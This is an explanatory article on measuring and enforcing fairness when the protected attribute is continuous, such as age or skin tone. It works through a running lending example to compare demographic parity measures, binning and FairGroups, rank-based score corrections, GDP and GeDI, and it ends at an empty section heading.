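# Fairness with continuous protected attributes: measuring dependence, estimating it, and protecting rare subgroups

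## What fairness means when the protected attribute is a number

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether a machine learning model's predictions disadvantage people because of characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or age, which are called protected or sensitive attributes. Most methods assume that a protected attribute sorts people into a few groups, such as men and women, but age and income are continuous. Skin tone can be treated either way. Annotators often place faces in the categories of a skin-tone scale, but as *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes, other researchers measure skin tone as a position in a colour space. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination by age as well as by sex. Yet Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*,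 call the literature on continuous attributes scarce, especially where the prediction is also a number.

A lender might score 1,000 loan applicants, aged 18 to 90, on a scale from 0 to 100 and want the scores not to depend unfairly on age. Age is the protected attribute, S. The features, X, are the model's inputs, such as income, debts and length of credit history. The outcome, Y, is whether the applicant repays, and the prediction, Ŷ, is the score. Leaving age out of X is not enough, because other features can act as proxies for it. For example, an applicant with a forty-year credit history cannot be 25. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, give the familiar example of redlining, in which a lender or insurer uses location and it stands in for ethnicity.

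### Demographic parity and separation

There are two ways to describe the scores at a given age s. The conditional average, E[Ŷ | S = s], is the mean score of applicants of that age. The conditional distribution, P(Ŷ | S = s), is the whole spread: what share of them score below 40, what share above 80, and so on. Scores and age are statistically independent when the conditional distribution is the same at every age, and therefore the same as the distribution among all applicants:

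P(Ŷ ∈ B | S = s) = P(Ŷ ∈ B) for every range of scores B and every age s.

If an applicant's score Ŷ is independent of their age S, usually written Ŷ ⊥ S, then knowing the age doesn't help predict the score, or vice versa.

Demographic parity began as a simpler condition. Suppose the lender only approves or refuses, and records only whether an applicant is under 40. Demographic parity then requires the same approval rate in both groups, P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1), and the difference between the two rates measures the violation. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work by Darlington in 1971. For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this equation is equivalent to Ŷ and S being independent. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, used that fact to define demographic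 parity for any S, number or category, as independence between Ŷ and S.

For approvals and refusals, equal averages and independence are equivalent, because the share approved determines the whole distribution. Scores, however, can have equal averages at every age and still depend on age. Suppose 30-year-olds all score between 55 and 65, with a mean of 60, while half of the 80-year-olds score 35 and half score 85, which also gives a mean of 60. If the lender refuses everyone below 50, it approves all of the 30-year-olds but only half of the 80-year-olds. For this reason, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) object to averages in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, and Lee and colleagues adopt full independence.

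Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, defend the weaker condition. They argue that if the concern is that people of one age get lower scores on average, forcing the spread and tails to match as well can reduce accuracy without addressing that concern. The right choice depends largely on how the score is used. If decisions are based on a cut-off, the tails matter a great deal. A lender that sets credit limits in proportion to the score has a better case for comparing only averages, but a group with widely spread scores will still contain more people with very small limits.

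Separation, also called equalized odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome (Ŷ ⊥ S | Y). Scores may differ between ages only to the extent that repayment rates do. Among applicants who repay, the distribution of scores must be the same at every age, and likewise among those who default.

### One applicant at each age

When S is a category, the lender can check demographic parity by counting. It compares the share of the 500 applicants under 40 who score above 50 with the share of the other 500 who do. This doesn't work when S is continuous. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) note in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that the training data then contain at most one observation at each exact value of the attribute, which is too few to estimate the distribution of scores at that value.

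Age in the lender's files comes close to this. Measured in days, it can take more than 26,000 values between 18 and 90. If the 1,000 applicants were spread evenly over these values, we would expect about 19 pairs to share an exact age, and nearly everyone else would have a unique age. Rounding to whole years helps, but leaves fewer than 14 applicants per year of age on average, and perhaps one or two at 88.

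So every method has to use data from applicants of nearby ages, which can hide a disparity that affects only a few ages. Suppose scores at any one age have a standard deviation of 15 points. The mean score of 14 applicants then has a standard error of about 4 points, too large to detect a modest disparity. Including everyone within five years on either side raises the sample to about 150 applicants and cuts the error to a little over 1 point. But suppose the model gives applicants aged 70 to 72 scores 20 points lower than everyone else, perhaps because it mishandles the change from salary to pension. An eleven-year window centred on 71 mixes three affected years with eight unaffected ones, and the 20-point gap shrinks to about 5.5. Where applicants are scarce, as they are in their late eighties, there may be no window wide enough to give a precise estimate and narrow enough to reveal the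 harm.

Methods differ in how they borrow information from applicants of other ages. Binning cuts the age range into intervals and treats each one as a group. Kong and colleagues use kernel smoothing, which weights the other applicants by how close they are in age. Petrulionyte and colleagues fit a regression of score on age, which gives an average score even at ages where nobody applied. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* uses the rate at which the prediction changes as age increases slightly, because comparing a continuous attribute at many separate points is impractical. Measures based on pairs of applicants never estimate the distribution at a single age, but they also treat 61 as closer to 60 than to 25. All of these methods assume that people of similar age receive similarly distributed scores, which can only be partly tested with the data.

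### Measure, estimator and training method

Papers on this subject often present three things under one name: a definition of unfairness, a way to compute it and an algorithm to reduce it. It is useful to evaluate them separately, because each can fail while the others work.

A dependence measure is a number that expresses how far two variables are from being independent. It is a property of the population, meaning everyone the lender might ever score, so nobody can observe it directly. An estimator approximates this number from the 1,000 available records. A training method changes the scoring model to reduce the estimate.

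Petrulionyte and colleagues use a measure called DPVar, the variance of the conditional average across the population. It is zero if the mean score is the same at every age, and it grows as the mean varies more with age. To estimate it, they fit a curve of score against age and compute the variance of the curve's height over the applicants. During training, every update to the scoring model changes the scores and hence the curve, so they refit the curve before each update, on data set aside for the purpose. The fairness term then pushes scores down at ages where the curve is above the overall mean and up where it is below, in proportion to the gap. If the curve fits poorly, the term would push the wrong applicants' scores, even if DPVar itself is a sensible measure.

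The choice of estimator can matter as much as the definition of fairness. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, took 22 prediction models on each of three datasets and ranked them by how strongly their predictions depended on a two-valued protected attribute. They estimated this dependence by training a classifier to guess the attribute from the prediction, and compared the rankings that different classifiers produced. Ordinary and ridge-penalised logistic regression, which are very similar, ranked the models identically. The rank correlation between ordinary logistic regression and a version with a Gaussian kernel, which can fit curved relationships, was 0.84 on law-school grades, 0.11 on community crime rates and −0.49 on insurance charges. On the insurance data, switching classifiers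 therefore tended to reverse which models counted as fairer, although the models and the criterion were unchanged. In simulations, the disagreement grew with the distance between the two groups, partly because the classifiers then produced probabilities very close to 1. The result covers only one family of estimators and does not show that all estimates of dependence are this fragile, but it arose even with two-valued attributes, which do not pose the lender's age problem.

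Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, aim to minimise the expected error over the population among all models whose unfairness stays below a tolerance ε. They replace each expectation with an average over the sample and prove that, as the sample grows, the resulting model does no worse in error than the ideal one and meets the tolerance. They divide both age and outcome into intervals, and their guarantee is weakest for the combinations with the fewest people.

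### Penalties, and other places to intervene

A tolerance is easy to interpret but awkward to enforce while training a neural network. The commoner approach is to add the measure to the training objective as a penalty:

minimise (prediction loss) + λ × (estimated dependence between Ŷ and S).

The weight λ sets how much dependence counts relative to loss. Suppose one scoring model has a loss of 100 and a dependence of 8, and another has a loss of 110 and a dependence of 2. With λ = 1 the totals are 108 and 112, so the first model is preferred. With λ = 2 they are 116 and 114, so the second is. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts. When λ is very large, the safest way to bring the penalty to zero is to give every applicant the same score, which is independent of age but useless to the lender. Dependence measures come in different units, so λ values can't be compared across them. Researchers therefore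 train a model at many values of λ and plot error against unfairness. Mary and colleagues, for instance, varied λ from 1/16 to 64.

The penalty used in training can differ from the measure that defines unfairness. Mary and colleagues define unfairness by the maximal correlation, the largest correlation obtainable after transforming both variables in any way. That is hard to minimise directly, so they penalise an upper bound that is easier to compute. A low bound guarantees a low maximal correlation, but a high bound doesn't show that the maximal correlation is high. They also compute the penalty on batches of 200 records, as is normal for neural networks. For the lender, the estimator would then see only 200 of the full 1,000 applicants at a time, fewer than three per year of age on average.

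Training with a penalty requires the protected attribute in the training data, but the finished model does not need it as an input. Lee and colleagues point out that this is useful where the law forbids using the attribute, as EU law does for gender in insurance pricing.

A lender could also change the data instead of the training objective. *FairReweighing* (2025) weights the training records using estimated densities, with the goal of separation. Kong and colleagues transform the features so that their distribution is nearly the same at every age. Models later built on these features then have nearly equal average scores across ages, within limits on the models' form. Störck and colleagues repeatedly find the direction in the data that best predicts the protected attribute and remove it. They use fairness measures only to judge the result.

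The remaining option is to adjust the scores after the model produces them. An applicant who ranks at the 70th percentile among people about her age could receive the score at the 70th percentile of all applicants. This works even on a model the lender bought and cannot retrain. However, the lender must know the applicant's age when it makes the decision, and the adjustment can give different scores to two people with identical finances. It also requires the distribution of scores at each age, which the lender must again estimate using applicants of nearby ages.

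### What to ask of a measure

Whichever route the lender takes, it needs a measure of whether it has worked, and there are many to choose from. One criterion is that the measure should be zero only when age and score are independent. Ordinary correlation doesn't meet this criterion. If ages are spread evenly around 54 and scores peak there and fall off equally on both sides, the correlation is zero even though age predicts the score well. A measure of average scores such as DPVar would detect that pattern but would miss the 80-year-olds with scattered scores. That may be acceptable if the lender deliberately chose equal averages as its goal.

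The amount of computation matters because a penalty must be recomputed at every training step. A measure that compares every pair of applicants requires 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 people and about 500 billion for a million. It also matters how close the estimate from the available data comes to the population value, and how much it depends on choices such as window width.

The last question is whether the measure responds to harm that falls on few people. Suppose five of the 1,000 applicants are over 85 and the model scores them 30 points lower than everyone else. One measure averages, over all applicants, the size of the gap between the mean score at each applicant's age and the overall mean. Here it is about 0.3 points. It would also be 0.3 points if the model scored the younger half of the applicants 0.3 points above the overall mean and the older half 0.3 points below it, a difference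 that would affect hardly any of them.

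## Dividing the attribute into groups

Binning is the simplest way to handle a continuous protected attribute, and it allows the use of familiar tests. Most of these tests compare one group's results with another's, but as *fairret* (2023) points out, a single continuous variable such as age offers no other group to compare with. One such test is the 80 percent rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates using in hiring. It flags a selection process if a disadvantaged group's success rate is 80% or less of the majority's. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) uses this rule to define disparate impact, the American legal term for a practice that appears neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups.

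Comparing bins also shows which group is worse off. If the model approves 40% of applicants over 60 and 60% of everyone else, the lender knows to examine how it treats older applicants. A single number for the dependence between score and age does not show which group is disadvantaged. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* makes this its main argument for keeping groups, and adds that rules such as the EU's AI Act emphasise reporting performance by demographic group.

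### What a boundary can hide

Binning requires someone to choose the boundaries between groups. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, ask whether a lender should treat each year of age as a group or use a few broad classes, such as under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60. The thresholds for broad classes could come from the age distribution of the lender's data or from common sense about how society divides people. They leave the question open but warn that the choice affects the result. For example, people under 30 may do as well overall as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

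Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly over the ages from 18 to 90. Then about 300 are under 40 and 700 are 40 or older, including 82 aged 60 to 65. The model approves 60% of applicants at every age except 60 to 65, where it approves 25 of the 82, or about 30%. If the lender splits the applicants at 40, the approval rate is 60% in the younger group (180 of 300) and 57% in the older group (396 of 700). The ratio is 0.94, well above 0.8, and the gap is about the size of its own standard error, so it could easily be chance. If the model approved 395 of the other 618 older applicants instead of 371, both groups would have an approval rate of exactly 60% and the gap would disappear.

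Narrower bins help detect a disparity only if they are narrow enough. In the original version of the example, the approval rate for a bin of ages 50 to 69 is 51%, which passes the 80 percent rule when compared with 60%, but the rate for ages 60 to 69 is 42%, which fails it.

American courts have faced a version of this problem. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works*, workers aged 50 and over claimed that job cuts had discriminated against them compared with colleagues in their forties, as described in *Third Circuit Recognizes Disparate Impact Age Claim for 50-and-Older Subgroup of Employees* by the law firm K&L Gates. A comparison of workers above and below 40 could miss such a pattern. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the claim in January 2017. It reasoned that the statute prohibits disparate impact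 based on age, not on whether someone is over 40, according to Seyfarth's *Third Circuit Plays the “Top Fifty” Hits, Allows ADEA Claim* (2017). The decision conflicted with those of three other appeals courts, as the National Law Review reported in *Third Circuit Makes it Easier to Prove ADEA Disparate Impact Claims* (2017).

The freedom to choose a boundary also makes results hard to interpret. Many fairness papers use a German dataset of 1,000 people with good or bad credit and split them at age 25. Feldman and colleagues say they chose this boundary because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination there. That is reasonable for a stress test, but a lender that wanted to appear fair could search for the boundary that shows the least discrimination.

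Binning also discards the order of values and the distances between them. With a cut at 40, applicants aged 39 and 41 belong to different groups, while those aged 41 and 89 belong to the same one. Even with many bins, a test designed for unordered categories gives the same result whether approval rates decline steadily with age or vary randomly. Using more bins also leaves fewer people in each, which makes the averages noisier.

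### An early comparison

Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, tested whether it helps to keep age numeric when it is the protected attribute. To their knowledge, nobody had used a continuous protected attribute before. They worked with decision trees, which repeatedly split the data on whichever feature best separates the outcomes, and with random forests, which combine many such trees. To make a tree fairer, they penalised splits that also separated people by the protected attribute. For numeric age, they based the penalty on how far each branch's average age was from the average before the split.

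Raff and colleagues used the German credit data, with the usual age cutoff of 25, and 147,471 health records, with a cutoff of 65. For each model, they computed the largest gap in average prediction between people below and above any single age boundary. On the German data, this gap was 0.0216 for a tree built to protect the two age groups and 0.0054 for one built to protect numeric age, with accuracies of 69.9% and 69.6% respectively. They attribute the larger gap to discrimination at ages near the cutoff, such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30, which protecting only two groups does not discourage.

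The evidence is weak, because these models may have learned very little. The fair random forests showed no disparity, gave each person the same prediction as that person's nearest neighbours, and had the same accuracy whichever feature the researchers protected. On the German data that accuracy was exactly 70%. Since 700 of the 1,000 people are good credit risks, a model that called everyone a good risk would produce all of these results. The single trees had nearly the same figures. When the researchers predicted length of hospital stay as a number, protecting numeric age gave slightly larger maximum gaps than protecting two age groups (0.0007 against 0.0005 for trees).

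### Letting the data choose the boundaries

Checking every boundary is still a sensible idea, and *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* extends it to several boundaries at once. Its algorithm, FairGroups, looks for the division that shows a disparity most clearly. The user decides on the number of groups, K. For any candidate division, the algorithm computes the gap between each group's approval rate and the rate for everyone:

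Φ(k) = P(approved | group k) − P(approved).

It then squares the gaps and averages them, weighting each group by its share of the population:

V = Σ P(group k) × Φ(k)².

The weighted average of the gaps themselves is always zero, so V is the variance between groups. FairGroups chooses the division with the largest V. In the lender's example, the overall approval rate is 57.6%. Cutting at 40 gives gaps of +2.4 and −1.0 percentage points and a V of about 0.0002. Three groups with boundaries at 60 and 66 give gaps of +2.4, −27 and +2.4 points and a V of about 0.0066, more than 25 times as large. K = 2 allows only one boundary, which cannot isolate the affected ages. The best cut, at 60, gives a difference of only about 6 points. The paper leaves the choice of K to future work.

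To keep the search finite, FairGroups allows boundaries only on a grid, such as whole years of age. It first counts the applicants and approvals between every pair of grid points. It gets each count from a neighbouring one by adding or subtracting a single grid cell, so a grid of M cells requires about M² steps. It stores the resulting gaps in a table, then tries every way of placing K − 1 boundaries, looks up the gaps and keeps the best division. With 73 one-year cells, there are 59,640 ways to form four groups and about 14 million ways to form six.

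The paper also offers a shortcut using k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts numbers into K clusters of similar values. It computes the gap in each grid cell and clusters the gaps, ignoring the ages. If the approval rate only rises or only falls with age, which the paper calls monotonic fairness, similar gaps belong to neighbouring ages and every cluster is an unbroken interval. Otherwise a cluster can skip ages. For the lender, two clusters would separate ages 60 to 65 from all others. The researchers want connected groups, so they regard this as a defect, but here it would be the most useful result. A more serious weakness is that k-means weights every grid cell equally, however few people it contains.

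FairGroups gives little weight to small groups. With two groups, V simplifies to π(1 − π)D², where π is one group's share of the population and D is the difference between the two approval rates. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size, but only about 0.005 when one contains five applicants out of 1,000. Suppose the model refuses all five applicants over 85 and approves 60% of the rest. Separating those five gives the same V as splitting the applicants into equal halves whose approval rates differ by 8.5 percentage points. This weighting is deliberate, because a very small group can look unusual just because it is small. But it means that FairGroups can overlook severe harm to a few people, so other remedies are needed to protect them.

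### How well the chosen groups work

In a synthetic test, the researchers drew 50,000 values of the attribute between 0 and 100. The probability of a positive outcome rose with the attribute through five levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. They set the number of groups to five and compared the resulting groups with the true ones using the Rand index, the share of all pairs of people that two groupings either both put together or both separate. FairGroups scored 0.99 when the values were uniform and 0.97 when they were concentrated in the middle. The k-means shortcut scored 0.97 and 0.80. Conditions were favourable because the algorithm was given the right number of groups, neighbouring levels were 20 percentage points apart, and the sample was fifty times the size of the lender's.

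The main experiment concerned skin tone. The researchers trained a neural network on 84,602 photographs of women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, to predict whether annotators had labelled each face "attractive". They describe this label as biased and chose it only for illustration. A proprietary algorithm estimated skin tone as an angle calculated from lightness and yellowness. The Fitzpatrick scale, used in dermatology, divides the range of angles into six skin types.

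With six groups, the between-group variance of the model's predictions was 0.078 for the Fitzpatrick types and 0.092 for FairGroups. FairGroups maximises this variance, so its value should be higher on the same photographs. A test on 26,906 photographs from a second collection, FFHQ, provides better evidence. The boundaries found on CelebA gave a variance of 0.090 there, compared with 0.079 for the Fitzpatrick types. The improvement therefore carried over to new faces, although the same model made the predictions.

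The choice of boundary mattered more with only two groups. The darker a face's skin, the less likely the model was to call the face attractive. Researchers often separate light from dark skin at a lightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. With that cut, both groups had gaps close to zero, and an auditor might have concluded that the model was fair. The two groups that FairGroups found made the disparity visible.

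### Replacing scores by ranks

Once the lender has groups, it can also correct finished scores by rank, in two steps. It first finds the applicant's rank within her own group, meaning the share of the group that scores no higher than she does. It then looks up the score at that rank in every group and averages these scores, weighting each group by its size. If F_s(y) is the share of group s scoring at most y, Q_t(u) is the score at rank u in group t, and p_t is group t's share of the population, the new score is

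Σ p_t × Q_t(u), where u = F_s(Ŷ).

Suppose there are 300 applicants under 40 and 700 aged 40 or over. A 30-year-old scores 66, which is the 70th percentile of the younger group. The 70th percentile of the older group is 56. Her new score is 0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 56 = 59, and an older applicant who scored 56 also receives 59.

This achieves demographic parity because the new score is computed only from a person's rank within their group, and that rank is independent of the group. In each group, 10% of people rank in the lowest tenth, half rank in the lower half, and so on.

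*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) and *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) independently proved that no other way of achieving parity between groups has a lower mean squared error. The proof assumes that the original score is the best possible prediction and has a continuous distribution in each group. The new scores follow a distribution called the Wasserstein barycenter. The squared Wasserstein distance between two groups is the average squared difference between their scores at the same rank. The barycenter is the distribution with the smallest weighted average of squared distances to the groups. If the lender's two groups differed by 10 points at every rank, younger applicants would lose 7 points and older ones would gain 3. The mean squared error would rise by 0.3 × 7² + 0.7 × 3² = 21,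 the smallest increase possible with exact parity between these groups.

Feldman and colleagues earlier applied a similar correction to the model's input features, replacing each value with the median of the groups' values at the same rank. They illustrate it with invented test scores that average 550 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of 100 and 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625.

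*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* applied a version of the score correction to the CelebA model, with a tolerance that lets the groups differ slightly. It measured the remaining dependence on skin tone with the maximal correlation (HGR).

| Groups used for the correction | Accuracy | HGR |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.793 | 0.126 |
| Fitzpatrick | 0.782 | 0.095 |
| k-means | 0.783 | 0.065 |
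| FairGroups | 0.781 | 0.039 |

All three corrections lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so better boundaries reduced dependence with almost no further loss of accuracy. The order of the methods is easier to trust than the size of the improvement, because two of the reported figures conflict. An HGR of 0.126 implies a between-group variance of at most about 0.004 for a yes-or-no prediction, but the paper reports 0.092 for the same model and attribute. At least one of these figures must be badly estimated or on a different scale.

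Group boundaries matter because this correction preserves the order of people within each group, so any disparity within a group remains. If applicants aged 60 to 65 are near the bottom of a group that covers everyone over 40, they remain near the bottom after the correction.

### Ranking people of exactly the same age

The lender could make the groups narrower and narrower until it ranks each applicant only among people of exactly her own age. In theory this gives full independence. Let F(y | s) be the share of all people aged s who would score at most y, and let U = F(Ŷ | S) be an applicant's rank at her own age. If scores are continuous, then at every age s and for every u between 0 and 1,

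P(U ≤ u | S = s) = u.

The right-hand side does not contain s, so U is independent of age. The score at rank U among all applicants is therefore also independent of age. The lender can break tied scores at random.

The lender must estimate F(y | s), which is difficult because there is often only one applicant of age s. That applicant ranks first in her group whatever her score. If the lender used these ranks, every applicant with a unique age would receive the same new score, which would be fair by this definition but useless.

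After the correction, the share of people below a given score may still differ between two groups. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the largest such difference, over all scores, is on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records from the smaller group used to compute the ranks. Lowering this bound to 0.1 takes about 3,600 such records from each group. With 35 or fewer, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing. The lender has only about 14 applicants per year of age, so the bound guarantees nothing for groups one year wide. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual differences may be much smaller.

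Recent research has made the correction more flexible, but it still relies on groups. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require parity only at chosen scores or ranks, which would suit a lender that cares mainly about its approval cut-off. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, cover lenders that don't know the protected attribute when they decide, but only for two groups. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) allows any finite number of groups.

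Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, avoid the need for groups by estimating ranks with a statistical model instead of using observed ranks. They point out that Feldman and colleagues' method needs plenty of data for each value of the protected attribute, which rules out continuous attributes. Their own method uses regression to estimate the distribution at each value, so data from people of nearby ages helps determine each person's rank. It adjusts features before training, but the same calculation works for a score. In principle it covers protected attributes of any kind, although they apply it only to race, in predictions of re-arrest in Broward County, Florida. They stress that the predictions get closer to being fair only as the estimated distributions improve.

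The correction can fail if the model of the spread is wrong, even if the averages are right. In the earlier example, the 30-year-olds all score between 55 and 65, while half of the 80-year-olds score 35 and half score 85. Suppose the lender correctly estimates an average of 60 at both ages, but assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 at every age. The corrected scores then put the 30-year-olds between the 37th and 63rd percentiles, and the 80-year-olds at the 5th or 95th. If the lender refuses everyone below the 30th percentile, it still turns away half of the 80-year-olds and none of the 30-year-olds.

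## Measures that ask for less than independence

The lender has too few applicants of any one age to check full independence well, but weaker requirements are easier to check. Generalized demographic parity (GDP) and generalized disparate impact (GeDI) depend only on how the average score changes with age. Pairwise parity depends only on how often older applicants rank above younger ones.

Two invented scoring models illustrate what each measure can miss. Under the U-shaped model, an applicant aged s scores 40 + (s − 54)²/36, so people aged 54 score 40, while those aged 18 or 90 score 76. A lender that requires a score of at least 50 refuses applicants between about 35 and 73 and accepts everyone else. Under the unequal-spread model, young applicants' scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60 and older applicants' scores are spread evenly from 10 to 90. Both groups average 50, but a threshold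 of 70 accepts none of the young applicants and 25% of the older ones.

### Generalized demographic parity

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, start from the curve m(s) = E[Ŷ | S = s], the average score at age s. GDP is the average distance between this curve and the overall mean:

GDP = E|m(S) − E[Ŷ]|.

The average is over people, so a gap at an age with few applicants adds little. If ages are spread evenly from 18 to 90, the U-shaped model has an overall mean of 52 and a GDP of about 9.2 points. The unequal-spread model has a GDP of zero.

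With only two groups, GDP is the ordinary gap between their averages multiplied by a constant. Let p be the share of applicants aged 40 or over, m(1) their mean score and m(0) the mean score of younger applicants. The overall mean is (1 − p)m(0) + p m(1). The younger group's mean therefore lies p × |m(1) − m(0)| from the overall mean, and the older group's lies (1 − p) × |m(1) − m(0)| from it. Weighting each distance by the size of the group gives

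GDP = (1 − p) × p × gap + p × (1 − p) × gap = 2p(1 − p) × gap.

If 700 of the 1,000 applicants are 40 or over and the two means differ by 10 points, GDP is 4.2; it would be 5 if the two groups were the same size. GDP and the gap rank scoring models in the same order on a given set of applicants. But two lenders with the same gap can have different values of GDP if the mix of ages among their applicants differs.

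DPVar, the variance measure that Petrulionyte and colleagues use, squares the same curve's distances from the overall mean, so large distances count for more than they do in GDP. DPVar is zero exactly when GDP is zero.

Jiang and colleagues compare the actual joint distribution of score and age with the one that independence would produce. They add up the differences, weighting each by the score at which it occurs, and prove that GDP is never larger than this total. A large GDP therefore proves that score and age are dependent, but they can be dependent even when GDP is zero. In the unequal-spread model with equal numbers of young and older applicants, the total is 37.5 points, yet GDP is zero because differences at the same age cancel when it is calculated. The surplus of older applicants with very high and very low scores exactly offsets the shortage in the middle.

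### GDP and adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, predicts the applicant's age from the score, while the scoring model is trained to make this prediction difficult. Jiang and colleagues rescale ages and scores to between 0 and 1 and give the adversary a reward of 1 − |predicted age − age|. They prove that the best adversary's average reward is at least GDP, and conclude that adversarial training implicitly minimises GDP.

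The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. An adversary that always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, so the best average reward is at least 0.5 for any scoring model. GDP cannot exceed 0.5 when scores lie between 0 and 1. The inequality therefore holds for every model, fair or unfair, and minimizing that reward need not reduce GDP.

The U-shaped model is a counterexample. Every score above 40 belongs to two ages at equal distances from 54, so the adversary's best guess is always 54. The adversary therefore gives the scoring model no training signal to change, although the scoring model's GDP is 9.2 points. This is a weakness of the particular reward, since an adversary that estimated a probability for each age could detect the pattern.

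### The 2022 experiments

Jiang and colleagues trained neural networks with GDP as the penalty and estimated the curve m(s) by kernel smoothing. They used four sources of data:

- Adult contains 1994 US census records for about 45,000 people. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, with age as the protected attribute.
- Crimes describes 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict the rate of violent crime, with the share of Black residents as the protected attribute.
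- Pokec is a Slovak social network, from which they took two samples of about 67,000 users. The task was to predict a user's field of work, with age as the protected attribute. The networks also used the links between users.
- Harris divides Harris County, Texas, into cells of about one square kilometre and links them by the movements of mobile devices. The task was to predict whether incomes in a cell were high or low, with the share of white residents as the protected attribute.

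The alternatives included adversarial training, a penalty based on the maximal correlation, and a GDP penalty computed from bins. When GDP was below 0.02 on Adult, the kernel-based penalty gave an accuracy more than 1% higher than the alternatives. On Crimes, it reduced the average error by more than 2%. On Pokec, it lowered GDP by at least 80% and reduced accuracy by 2%, for both samples and all three network designs. The alternatives lost more accuracy. On Harris, the kernel-based penalty gave the best trade-off between accuracy and GDP. Reducing the protected attribute to two groups made the adversarial and maximal-correlation methods worse. Both were also unstable in training, and a larger penalty weight did not always make their predictions fairer.

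The comparison favoured the GDP penalty because the researchers judged every method by GDP, estimated with kernel smoothing. Methods that aim at full independence give up accuracy to remove differences in spread, which GDP does not measure. The results are good evidence that a GDP penalty lowers GDP with little loss of accuracy, but weak evidence that it produces fairer models by any other standard.

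GDP's grid of attribute values becomes unmanageable with many protected attributes. The regression curve of Petrulionyte and colleagues avoids this problem. They tested their method on data built from 21 regression datasets and on the Crimes dataset, using ten demographic attributes at once for the latter. They report trade-offs between error and DPVar competitive with or better than those of adversarial training, a kernel-based penalty and a two-dimensional version of GDP. They too scored the methods by the measure their own method minimises.

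### Generalized disparate impact

GDP treats every departure from a flat average alike, whatever its shape. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, propose a measure that lets the user decide which shapes count. The lender first chooses some functions of age, f₁ to f_k, such as s, s² and s³. It then finds the combination that best fits the scores by least squares, which means choosing the coefficients β₀ to β_k that minimise

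Σ (Ŷᵢ − β₀ − β₁f₁(Sᵢ) − … − β_k f_k(Sᵢ))².

GeDI is the sum of the absolute coefficients, leaving out the constant β₀:

GeDI = |β₁| + … + |β_k|.

The paper expresses each coefficient as βⱼ = d × αⱼ, where the absolute values of the αⱼ add up to 1. GeDI is the absolute value of the scale factor d, which equals the sum of the absolute values of the βⱼ.

With a single function, f₁(s) = s, the best fit is a straight line and GeDI is its absolute slope:

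GeDI = |cov(S, Ŷ) / var(S)|.

If the fitted line falls by 0.2 points per year of age, GeDI is 0.2. If S takes only the values 0 and 1, the slope is the gap between the two groups' average scores, without the factor 2p(1 − p) that appears in GDP. When ages follow a bell curve and the average score changes steadily with age, GDP is about 0.8 times the slope times the standard deviation of age, so what counts as unfair is nearly the same under both measures.

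Unlike a correlation, a slope measures the size of a disparity. If the lender moves every score halfway towards the overall mean, GeDI falls by half but the correlation between age and score does not change. Giuliani and colleagues criticise the maximal correlation for the same insensitivity to the size of a disparity.

Like ordinary correlation, the linear version of GeDI misses the U-shaped model because the best straight line is flat. Adding s² lets GeDI detect it. Giuliani and colleagues illustrate the effect of the degree with an outcome that follows 4 sin(x) + x² plus noise, for x between −π and π. They change the outcomes as little as possible to bring GeDI to zero. With degree 1, most of the pattern remains. Degree 2 removes the U-shape but leaves the wave. Degree 3 also removes nearly all of the wave, because a cubic curve follows it closely.

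Too high a degree can make GeDI measure noise. If every applicant has a unique age, for example, a polynomial of high enough degree passes through every score. Giuliani and colleagues recommend choosing a family of functions that suits the problem and is easy to interpret, then setting the degree low enough to avoid overfitting. Polynomials describe broad shapes, while sines and cosines suit repeating patterns.

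Above degree 1, the size of GeDI also depends on how the lender records age. The U-shaped score equals s²/36 − 3s + 121, where s is the applicant's age in years, so its degree-2 GeDI is about 3.03. If the lender instead records t, the number of years above or below 54, the same score equals 40 + t²/36 and its GeDI is about 0.03. A value of zero means the same thing either way, but any other limit could be strict or lenient depending on which age the lender counts from.

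### Forbidding some shapes and permitting others

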